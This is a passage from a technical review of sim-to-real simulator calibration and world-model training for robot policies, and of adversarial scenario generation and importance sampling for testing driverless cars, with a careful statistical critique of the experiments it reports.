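1. Draw many sets of simulator parameters from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The parameters include the damping of the robot's joints and, depending on the task, the stiffness of a rope or the friction of a drawer handle.
2. Train a policy across the resulting simulators.
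3. Run this policy three times on the real robot, recording the joint angles and the position of one tracked object.
4. Run the same policy in simulation with 9,600 newly drawn sets of parameters, and measure how far each simulated trajectory is from the real ones.
5. Shift μ and Σ towards the sets that gave the smallest distances.

The distance in step 4 is a weighted sum of the absolute and squared differences between simulated and real observations. In the peg task, the peg's position counted 20 times as much as the joint angles. Steps 4 and 5 can repeat with the same three real rollouts (3 times in the peg task and 20 times in the drawer task), so each round needs very little robot time.

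Step 5 also limits how far the new distribution can move from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit is necessary because the policy was trained for the old distribution. In a very different simulator, the policy might behave erratically, and its trajectory would be little help in judging whether the parameters were right.

In step 4, the policy chooses its own actions instead of repeating the commands recorded on the real robot. To repeat the commands faithfully, the experimenters would have to keep setting the simulator to the robot's exact state, including the bend of the rope, which they could not track. SimOpt also needs no reward on the real robot, because it calculates all rewards in simulation.

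In the peg task, a two-armed ABB robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. It missed at first, came closer after one round of refitting, and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials after two (95% confidence interval 68 to 99%). In the drawer task, a Franka arm at first pushed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced the gripper open. After one round, it succeeded in all 20 trials (95% confidence interval 83 to 100%). The refits used only six real rollouts for the peg and three for the drawer.

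The policy did not train on the real rollouts, so they could help only by changing the simulator. This makes SimOpt stronger evidence for recalibration than a method that also trains the policy on real data. But the successful policies had also received further training, and Chebotar and colleagues describe the earlier failures without giving a success rate. A control policy with the same amount of extra training in the original simulators would show whether refitting caused the improvement. They compared refitting with fixed randomization only in simulation. When they moved the cabinet 15 cm from its original position, three rounds of SimOpt were enough to open the drawer, and a 22 cm shift took five. Fixed randomization would have needed a range so wide that training failed.

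Refitted parameters can match the recorded movements without being physically correct. Chebotar and colleagues found that changes in the joints' damping could offset errors in their compliance, or flexibility. As with low friction and brake delay in the braking car, a wrong combination that fits the recorded movements can still mispredict new ones.

### Following the gradient, and exploring where the simulator is wrong

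SimOpt has to try thousands of parameter sets because its simulator cannot calculate which way to change them. A differentiable simulator can. For each parameter, it computes how a small change would alter the predicted movement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer*, start the simulator from each recorded real state, apply the recorded action, and compare the predicted next state ŝ with the real one s. They then adjust the parameters θ by gradient descent:

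θ ← θ − η ∇_θ (1/T) Σ ℓ(s_{t+1}, ŝ_{t+1}(θ)),

where ℓ measures the prediction error, T is the number of recorded steps and η sets the size of each adjustment.

Their second idea is to influence what data is collected by giving the policy a bonus during training for each step that would shift the distribution of the simulated data. The bonus equals that shift multiplied by the divergence between real and simulated data measured in the last round. A large mismatch therefore encourages unusual movements, and the bonus disappears as the mismatch shrinks. The bonus has a similar purpose to Dann and colleagues' data-collection policy, which seeks out states where the simulator is inaccurate.

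Xu and colleagues tuned the simulator's parameters only in their two robot-arm tasks. In one, an arm had to push a block to a target, but a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization let the gripper slip along the block and missed. After three rounds of tuning, the block reached the target, and the divergence between its real and simulated positions fell from 16.4 to 1.0 in one direction and from 36.3 to 0.8 in the other. The trajectories used in this comparison are averages of three runs. In three trials of the other task, the errors in a T-shaped object's final angle were smaller.

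The experiment with a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walking in a circle used only the bonus and left the simulator's parameters unchanged. The error in turning rate fell from 0.334 to 0.052 rad/s over three rounds, and the error in forward speed fell from 0.194 to 0.051 m/s. The divergence between real and simulated forward speed also fell, from 48.3 to 4.4. Since the simulator had not changed, a falling divergence does not prove that a simulator has improved. The policy may have moved to behaviour that the simulator already predicted well, which could also explain part of the improvement in the arm tasks.

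In the Go2 experiments, the robot walked with no load, with a centred load of 2.5 kg, and with the same load placed further forward. Each round supplied about a minute of real walking. Xu and colleagues used this data to calculate the bonus for one policy and, as a control, added the same data directly to the training data of another. The policy trained with the bonus tracked its target speeds better in every round, while the control policy hardly improved.

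This control is not very demanding, because a minute of real data makes little difference when mixed with a huge amount of simulated data. Giving the real data more weight would have made the comparison fairer. Since the simulator's parameters did not change, the experiment is evidence for the bonus and not for recalibration. To test recalibration, Xu and colleagues would have to repeat the arm tasks with the bonus but fixed parameters.

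Making the simulator's images look more like real ones did not improve the results and seemed to make the adaptation less stable. This may be because lighting and reflections affect the images but not the way objects move.

Researchers still use the older approach of correcting actions, as well as parameter fitting. ASAP (2025) teaches humanoid robots agile whole-body movements. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a second policy adds a correction to each action to compensate for the simulator's imperfections. ASAP learns this correction from recordings of the real robot and applies it inside the simulator while the main policy trains further, much as Hanna and Stone did for walking. A correction applied only on the robot would add to the controller and leave the simulator as inaccurate as before.

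### World models that predict too many successes

Soft towels, spilling peanuts and pens on whiteboards are hard to describe with a few physical parameters. For such tasks, researchers increasingly use world models that generate video. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend in which researchers first used world models to check or rank planned actions, then trained policies inside them, and most recently began improving the world model and the policy together.

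Three loops of the last kind appeared in February 2026: *World-VLA-Loop* by Liu, Bai and colleagues, *VLAW* by Guo, Lee and colleagues, and *WoVR* by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues. All three retrain the world model on the policy's rollouts, but they differ in how often they retrain it and how they determine whether a simulated attempt succeeded.

| Experiment | Refits | Rollouts used to fit the world model | Judge of simulated attempts |
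|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, real robot | One | About 100 successes and near-successes per task, then rollouts of the trained policy | Reward predictor built into the world model |
| Guo and colleagues, real robot | Two | 50 per task category in each round, in five categories | Vision-language model, retrained in the first round |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated benchmark | One | 1,500 from the old policy, then 1,000 from the improved one | Small image classifier |
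| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | None | 120 to 210 per task | Small image classifier |

Robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so world models that learn from them are trained on few failures. Guo and colleagues took 50 short recordings of a robot handling an object, fed the recorded actions into world models, and checked whether the predicted outcomes matched the real ones. A model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 recordings in which the robot had failed. After additional training on the policy's own rollouts, the model made this mistake in only 1 of the 20, but it correctly predicted 26 of the 30 successes, down from 28.

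This is direct evidence that the policy's own data corrected the world model where it mattered most, because a policy trained in the first model would often have been rewarded for a failed grasp. But the better model had both more data and more failures in its data, so the test does not show which of the two improved it. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the failures matter. When they left out attempts that had narrowly failed, the share of real-robot test cases in which the generated video showed the right outcome fell from 90% to 54%.

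The judge can also overestimate success. Guo and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on real rollouts that people had labelled as successes or failures. When they asked for a yes or no, the model accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts in a test set of 40. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes. They retrained the judge only in the first round, but updated the world model in both. As the policy changes, it may produce new kinds of failure that were not in the judge's training data.

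### What thirty trials can show

Liu and colleagues tested their loop on a Franka arm with two tasks, placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. They first trained a policy by imitation, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside a world model. They then ran the improved policy on the real robot, added these rollouts to the data and refitted the world model. Finally, they trained a new policy in the refitted model, starting from the original imitation policy rather than the improved one.

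Each policy was tested in 30 real trials per task. The table shows the number of successes, with 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate.

| Task | Imitation only | First world model | Refitted world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 4 of 30 (4–31%) | 11 of 30 (20–56%) | 15 of 30 (31–69%) |
| Cube into dustpan | 8 of 30 (12–46%) | 12 of 30 (23–59%) | 16 of 30 (34–72%) |

The main results are increases from 13.3% to 50.0% and from 26.7% to 53.3%. The 95% intervals for these increases are about 13 to 55 and 2 to 47 percentage points, respectively, so the loop as a whole very probably helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

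Most of the cup improvement and half of the cube improvement came before the refit. The refit accounts for at most four additional successes per task, and the interval for each gain runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 36. Across both tasks, there were 23 successes in 60 trials before the refit and 31 in 60 after it, a difference that could still be due to chance. If the true success rates for the cup were 37% and 50%, the experimenters would have needed about 215 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

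The recordings also suggest that the refit helped. In the cube task, the first policy exploited the simulator by learning to move the gripper in front of the cube, a movement whose result the first world model did not predict accurately. After Liu and colleagues added real rollouts of that policy, the new world model handled such movements better, and the next policy positioned the gripper more precisely. But the new world model also had more data. To test whether rollouts of the improved policy were especially useful, they would have had to refit another model on equally many new rollouts of the old policy.

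The other ablations test the design of the world model, which includes a small network that predicts reward and is trained together with the video generator. Without this network, the generated video showed the right outcome in 80% of real-robot test cases instead of 90%. The network was also better at judging outcomes than an off-the-shelf vision-language model, with 94% accuracy on real-robot cases compared to 84%. Its accuracy was lower on the cube task, at 78%, so the policy there still trained with many wrong rewards. These tests show that a better world model can be built, but they don't measure how much repeated refitting contributes.

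### Better simulator or more data?

Guo and colleagues compared their loop with filtered imitation, which uses the same number of real attempts but no simulator. The five task categories were stacking blocks, opening books, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing circles. In each round, the robot made 50 attempts in each category. Filtered imitation trained the policy on the successful attempts and discarded the failures. The loop also used the real successes, but then refitted the world model on all the real attempts and generated 500 simulated attempts per task. It trained the policy on the simulated attempts that the judge accepted.

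| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Refitted world model | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

Each figure is an average over 250 real trials. The final difference of 11.6 points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The difference was largest for drawing (78% versus 56%) and smallest for stacking and opening books (4 points each). The world model made it possible to learn from failures because it could start from the first image of a failed attempt and generate many other attempts, some of which succeeded.

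However, most of the improvement over the original policy did not depend on the simulator. Filtered imitation alone raised the success rate by 29.2 points. In the second round, filtered imitation gained 10.4 points and the full loop gained 12.4, so the second refit added little to the lead the loop already had.

The loop made better use of the same real data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting the world model, because Guo and colleagues did not train a policy in a world model without the refit. That control would use the same real successes for the policy but generate the 500 simulated attempts with the model trained only on expert demonstrations. The control policy would probably do worse, since that model predicted success for more than half of the failed interactions, but the experiment would measure how much worse. In an ablation on the drawing task, the success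 rate fell when Guo and colleagues halved the number of simulated attempts, and also when they removed the real successes from the policy's training, so both kinds of data contributed.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to isolating the refit. They used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, as the real world. Their policy trained in a world model fitted to 1,500 rollouts of the original policy. They then collected 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy, refitted the world model once and trained further. For comparison, they fitted another world model to 2,500 rollouts of the original policy. The average success rates on two groups of ten tasks were:

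| World model's training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training in a world model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 rollouts of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original and 1,000 of the improved policy | 82.5% |

Adding 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy raised success by 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 points for 1,000 rollouts of the old policy. This 5-point advantage fits the theoretical argument that a simulator should be accurate in the states the current policy visits. But the first 1,500 rollouts had already made possible a gain of 25.8 points, about five times the size of that advantage. Reinforcement learning results also vary between training runs, so the 5-point difference would be more convincing if it held up over several repetitions.

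Before the refit, the policy's success rate inside the world model kept rising during training while its rate in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting the model's errors. After the refit, the two rates were closer together. Paired tests can show how well simulated scores predict real ones in general, which is a separate question.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether their method made better use of data than training without a simulator. When they used 2,500 LIBERO rollouts directly for reinforcement learning, the success rate across four groups of tasks rose from 40.5% to 44.6%. Their full method reached 69.5% with the same number of rollouts. WMPO, an earlier world-model method without a refit, reached 50.9%, but it also used a different video generator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the refit.

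Part of the method's advantage came from where its simulated rollouts began. Because prediction errors add up over a rollout, Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually failed. These late starts required no additional data, and without them success on the two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Training in a fitted world model raised success rates on two physical robots, each tested on three tasks with 30 trials per task. The average rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a cheaper AgileX arm with noisier position readings. WMPO reached 64.5% on the Franka arm and 18.9% on the AgileX arm. A different starting policy improved from 34.4% to 56.7% on the AgileX arm. None of these results tests repeated refitting, because Jiang and colleagues skipped that step on the real robots to save effort. Instead, they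 fitted each world model once, using rollouts of several versions of the policy saved during its imitation training. These versions behaved differently enough to give the model more varied data. If these data cover most of what the improved policy will do, they could replace some of the later refits.

The LIBERO comparison still needs to be run on a physical robot. Experimenters would refit one world model on new rollouts of the old policy and another on the same number of rollouts of the improved policy, then train a policy in each model and test both on the robot. If the true success rates were 77.5% and 82.5%, as in LIBERO, they would need about 1,000 real trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

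## Experiments on generating rare driving situations

In the robot experiments, real-world data made the simulator more accurate. Developers of driverless cars also use their records to add dangerous situations to the simulator, because ordinary driving contains so few. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo's engineers looked through a random sample of their fleet's recordings and judged that in about half of them only the company's own car was moving. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) describes how a policy that imitates such recordings can learn to keep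 its current speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

Developers can find hard moments in recorded drives and vary them, search for traffic that makes the policy fail, sample dangerous events more often, or generate new scenes with a world model. According to *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), methods that train on replays, curricula or adversarial traffic differ mainly in which scenes they present and much less in how the policy learns from them.

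### Finding hard moments and varying them

*World Engine* (2026) presents a method with five steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate recorded human driving.
2. Let it plan a path through each recorded scene while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Keep the scenes in which it hits something or leaves the road.
3. Reconstruct these scenes in 3D from the recorded images, with every vehicle as a separate object that the simulator can move.
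4. Use a learned model of traffic behaviour to create up to hundreds of variations of each scene, such as one in which a neighbouring car suddenly cuts in.
5. Train the policy further by reinforcement learning on the variations. Mix in ordinary recordings, and penalize the policy for moving far from its original behaviour.

The policy's own failures determine which scenes it practises. Because the traffic in step 2 cannot react, some of these failures may be artefacts of the replay. The method also misses any kind of danger that the fleet has never recorded, and the reconstructed images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route.

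Simulating a new policy on millions of recordings takes a lot of computation. Bronstein and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a ten-second recording whether a simulated car would crash or nearly crash. The training examples came from simulations Waymo had already run to test other driving policies, and included 5,600 recordings with a crash or near-crash and 80,000 without one. The network gives each recording a difficulty score, so all the recordings can be ranked without simulating each one.

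### Searching for traffic that makes the agent fail

In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and others applied to driverless cars in 2018, a reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the other road users and earns a reward when the tested car fails. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), ran a search of this type with the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle chose one of 31 accelerations or a lane change to the left or right. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning made no progress because almost none of the steps affected whether a crash happened. When Feng and colleagues trained only on the critical steps, discarding 99.3% of the data, the algorithm learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in.

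Adversarial trajectory optimization is more direct. It calculates how a small change in another vehicle's steering or acceleration would affect the risk of a collision, and changes the vehicle's path accordingly. For a policy that drives from camera images, this would require rendering new video at every step of the search. Seyam and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. Copy the part of the policy that plans the car's path. Train a small adapter that feeds it the positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images.
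2. Adjust one other vehicle's controls by gradient descent until it would reach the same place as the car at the same time. Penalties keep it on the road and within realistic limits.
3. Repeat the search for different approach angles and timings, and keep the closest attack in each scene.
4. Hold the attacker's path fixed and compute the escape path with the most clearance. Discard the scene if no path stays at least 4 m clear after a one-second reaction delay, which happened for 15% of attacks.
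5. Render the remaining scenes as video and train the real policy to follow the escape paths.

For 50 scenes, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and the rendering about 70. Searching with the real policy and rendered video would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. The copy only approximates the real policy, and on ordinary recordings it predicted just over half of the real policy's collisions, so the search probably misses some weaknesses. But the attacks did transfer to the two original policies, which hit the attacker in 32 and 26 of their 50 rendered scenes.

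Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, choose among likely paths instead of computing a new one. A traffic-prediction model proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, and CAT compares each with the policy's last five attempts at the same scene. The score of path i is

P(path i) × Σⱼ P(attempt j) × 0.99ᵏ,

where k is the time step at which path i and attempt j collide. If they never collide, attempt j adds nothing. The path with the highest score becomes the next training scene, so an unlikely manoeuvre wins only if it is much more likely to cause a crash. This takes about 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with two and a half minutes for the earlier method STRIVE. CAT can therefore keep generating new attacks while the policy improves.

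*CriticalScenes* can search without a policy because it times each collision to the car's recorded drive. It produced 188 usable scenes from 53 ordinary ones. Once a scene has been reconstructed, each new variation takes about 2.8 minutes to compute.

### Sampling dangerous events more often

A search can find a crash without revealing how often it would happen. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for this with weights. If P(x) is the probability of a run x in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate after n runs is

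(1/n) Σ 1_crash(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where 1_crash is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as every crash that can happen in natural traffic can also happen in the altered simulator.

Suppose a car pulls out in front of the tested car in one of every million natural runs, and the simulator raises this probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Each occurrence then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. If the event occurs ten times in 1,000 runs, its estimated probability is 10 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches its natural probability. If five of the ten occurrences end in a crash, the estimated rate of such crashes is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating the event's probability to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 3,000 runs in this simulator, compared with 30 million in natural traffic.

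The weights cannot correct an error in P. If cars really pull out five times in a million runs, each occurrence should have a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the simulator assigns 10⁻⁴. The estimate is a fifth of the correct value, and more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The correct value of P has to come from real-world records, which are scarce for rare events. If a fleet has recorded an event only twice, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 30 times the lower end.

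Weights can also become very uneven. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.00003. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues let all vehicles behave naturally most of the time and use a neural network only at critical moments, to raise the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Training penalizes the network for crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate noisy.

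The method needed far fewer tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

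On the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, and the weighted method gave the same rate within its margin of error, even though 3.21 × 10⁻³ of its runs ended in a crash. This confirms that the weights recover the simulator's own crash rate, but not that this rate is right for real roads.

The track tests used a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car's steering and braking were real, but the probabilities used to calculate the weights still came from a traffic model.

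*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) builds a driving test on the same principle. In about 3,500 simulated runs, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) found design flaws. In one run, the tested car yielded to a vehicle facing a red light because it predicted that the vehicle would drive on.

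Training on rare events usually omits the weights, because they would make dangerous scenes count as little as they do in ordinary driving. In Seyam and colleagues' experiments, generated scenes made up 13.6% of the training samples, more than 450 times the share of dangerous interactions on the road. Without the weights, a policy may learn to act as if danger were far more common than it is.

### Generating scenes with a world model

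In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images.

To generate a scene with Waymo's model, an engineer starts from a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written description. Text instructions can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a new scene. Layout controls place other road users, set the traffic lights and alter the road. The model also takes driving actions as input, so the scene changes when the simulated car takes a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. When the new route is very different from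 the recorded one, the model's images degrade less than those from a 3D reconstruction.

However, developers have little to check such scenes against. Few recordings show how furniture floats down a street, and without knowing how often this happens naturally, developers can't use importance sampling to turn failures into a crash rate. Waymo's announcement gives examples but no measurements of whether training on them makes the cars safer. Most deployed systems still reconstruct recorded scenes and alter the traffic, according to kashyap7x in *World Modeling for Physical AI*.

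### Early training experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others, all in simulation. They compared CAT with plain replay, with attacks that followed fixed rules, and with attacks generated once before training:

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
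| Replay | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated once | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

CAT also generated the adversarial test traffic, which favours the policy trained with CAT. The result in recorded traffic is more convincing, because CAT reduced crashes by a third without reducing route completion. CAT also did better than training on attacks generated only once, which suggests that the attacks should be updated as the policy changes. The rule-based attacks made the policy too cautious, and it completed about ten percentage points less of its route.

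Bronstein and colleagues changed how often the policy trained on each recording, without generating new scenes. Their data came from more than 14,000 hours of driving by Waymo's fleet. They trained each version of the policy ten times and tested it in simulation on 20,000 ordinary recordings. A policy trained on a random tenth of the data collided in 1.50% of the tests, about the same as the 1.46% for one trained on all of it. Training on only the easiest tenth raised the rate to 4.15%.

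Three other versions favoured difficult recordings and also used only a tenth of the data. In a gradual curriculum, the share of the hardest recordings rose from 10% to about 36% during training. This lowered the collision rate to 1.25%, about 15% lower than for the policy trained on all the data, while progress along the route fell from 81.2% to 80.5% of the recorded car's distance.

Training only on the hardest tenth gave a similar collision rate, 1.23%, but progress fell to 78.0%. On easy recordings, this policy left the road or its route more often. The gradual curriculum had the fewest failures overall.

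### Fifty scenes aimed at one policy

In one of the most informative comparisons, Seyam and colleagues took two published driving policies, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and trained only their planning parts further. The policies had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions, so they needed better planning more than better perception. Each version trained on 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary driving. The researchers tested the policies in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulation in which the car meets stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicles, and averaged the results over three training runs.

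| Generated training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small driving errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses, not aimed at any policy | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of targeting, because the same method generated both sets of scenes, with the same kind of escape path. Training on scenes aimed at the other policy gave SparseDrive most of the improvement it got from scenes aimed at itself, but gave DiffusionDrive only about a third. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included oncoming and braking vehicles. If such differences are common, edge cases built for an old policy may be much less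 useful for its successor.

Better escape paths explain part of the method's advantage over scripted scenes. When Seyam and colleagues gave the scripted scenes escape paths from their method, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, still well above the 19.2% with the method's own scenes.

They also trained DiffusionDrive to brake as hard as possible in every scripted scene, which gave a collision rate of 33.1%. This is close to the 30.8% for computed escapes because stopping is usually enough when only one vehicle is a threat. NeuroNCAP therefore barely penalizes excessive braking. On ordinary recordings, the collision rate hardly changed, and the planned paths deviated from the human driver's by at most 6 cm more than before. But this check was open-loop, so it can miss a tendency to slow down that builds up as the car drives.

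*CriticalScenes* trained SparseDrive on 100 generated scenes and also tested it on NeuroNCAP, where its collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The starting rate was almost twice that in the experiments of Seyam and colleagues, so the set-ups evidently differed and the final rates are not comparable. Before this training, the developers had given SparseDrive a larger set of possible manoeuvres, including evasive ones. This change alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training.

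SparseDrive became worse at ordinary driving, and the average error in its planned position three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m. Training another policy, UniAD, on the same scenes reduced its average error in new dangerous scenes from 16.8 m to 2.0 m, but its closed-loop collision rate only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%. Evidently, a policy that can reproduce an escape path may still crash when it has to keep replanning.

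### How generated danger makes a policy too cautious

If a crash is unavoidable, the policy gets a large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action would have been better. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such scenes make the policy drive too cautiously. They retrained their generator so that it more often produced scenes a rule-based expert driver could survive. Another network predicted the policy's chance of success in each scene, so they could choose scenes of suitable difficulty. In simulation, the method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the comparison methods and improved route completion in both normal and adversarial traffic.

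*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) also shows that the choice of attacks affects how well the trained policy drives. In ordinary recorded traffic, a policy trained with the paper's method, SAGE, drove 29% faster than one trained with CAT and completed 77% of the route, compared with 67%. The collision rates were similar, at 16% for SAGE and 18% for CAT.

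A combined reward can hide such trade-offs. In *Adv-BMT* (2025), training on scenes from STRIVE gave the highest reward among the older methods in dangerous test scenes, but also a higher collision rate (29%). *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) tests its policies separately on 200 ordinary scenes and a set of difficult ones, and measures route completion as well as collisions.

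*World Engine* compared several ways to further train one policy. Success meant driving through a four-second dangerous scene without hitting anything or leaving the road. The ordinary-driving score is open-loop and ranges from 0 to 100.

| Further training | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Ordinary-driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Recorded ordinary scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
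| Recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Replays of generated rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Closed-loop simulation of rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Closed-loop simulation with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

Training on replays of generated scenes made the policy too cautious. The success rate rose by 13.5 points, but progress fell by almost a third and ordinary driving got worse. In closed-loop simulation, where the policy could learn from the consequences of its own actions, varied traffic raised the success rate to 88.9% without lowering the ordinary-driving score. But it also reduced progress from 56.7 to 47.7, so part of its benefit may have come from slower driving.

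The base policy learned from about 50,000 recorded scenes. After further training with the full method, it did better than a policy that learned from more than twice as many scenes but had no further training.

### Production software and road tests

The training experiments with CAT, Waymo's curricula, SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive, UniAD and SAGE took place only in simulation. *World Engine* also reports tests on real roads, with a driving system that Huawei has installed in more than a million vehicles. The developers took a base policy trained on over 80,000 hours of driving, trained it further on generated scenes, and ran it on the vehicle's own computer in closed-loop simulation. In 643 cut-in scenes, collisions fell by 45.5%. In 1,206 other rare scenes, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%, and collisions at intersections by 24.1%.

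In 10,986 common scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with stationary objects by 20.0%, so safety in everyday traffic did not get worse. But all six reported measures concern safety, so they don't show whether the car became slower or more hesitant.

The developers then drove about 200 km in Shanghai with each policy. The original policy needed one safety intervention, when a neighbouring car began to merge and the policy tried to accelerate. The retrained policy needed none. This difference could easily be due to chance, because a single intervention would be equally likely with either policy if both were equally safe. Even if the original policy needs one intervention every 200 km on average, the developers would have to drive about 9,000 km with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting that the retraining had halved the rate.

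These results come from a single round of finding failures and retraining. When the developers repeated the process with their smaller research policy, it tended to become unstable, perhaps because a network with 58 million parameters could not learn the corrections without losing earlier skills. It is unclear whether larger policies would avoid this, since *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that most current work uses feedback data for only one stage of further training.

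## How critics score generated cases, and how critics are tested

CAT takes 3.3 seconds per scene, so one computer running it could generate about 26,000 attacks a day. That is too many for people to inspect, so a critic has to select the situations worth training on. A critic also has to score how the agent behaves in them, which is a separate job. A crash counts against the agent, but it doesn't show that the situation was useful for training, because the crash may have been unavoidable.

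### Five criteria for a situation

Plausibility is how likely a situation is to occur in reality. Developers can fit a probability model to recorded traffic and compute the likelihood of the generated movements. They can also train a classifier to tell real scenes from generated ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and correctly outputs the probability D that a scene is real, then D/(1 − D) is the scene's probability in real traffic divided by its probability under the generator. A D of 0.1 means the generator produces such scenes nine times as often as they occur in real traffic.

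Both methods are least reliable for edge cases, because the real data contain so few of them. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested whether ADAPT, a learned traffic model, could reproduce how drivers respond to an oncoming car in their own lane. It did so poorly, probably in part because its training data contained too few such conflicts. A classifier can also detect flaws in the rendering instead of implausible driving.

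People can judge plausibility directly. For *ReactDrive* (2026), 34 raters made 623 comparisons of generated driving videos without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged separately whether the other vehicles reacted appropriately, whether the car followed the requested action, and whether the images looked plausible. With a single overall rating, a video could score well for its sharp, realistic images even if a van in it ignored the car in front.

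Severity is how dangerous a situation is. One measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s leaves 2 seconds. This is easy to compute but also easy to misread. If it includes only distance along the road, it falls to zero whenever one car safely overtakes another in the next lane. If the vehicles collide, the simulator can also record the impact speed.

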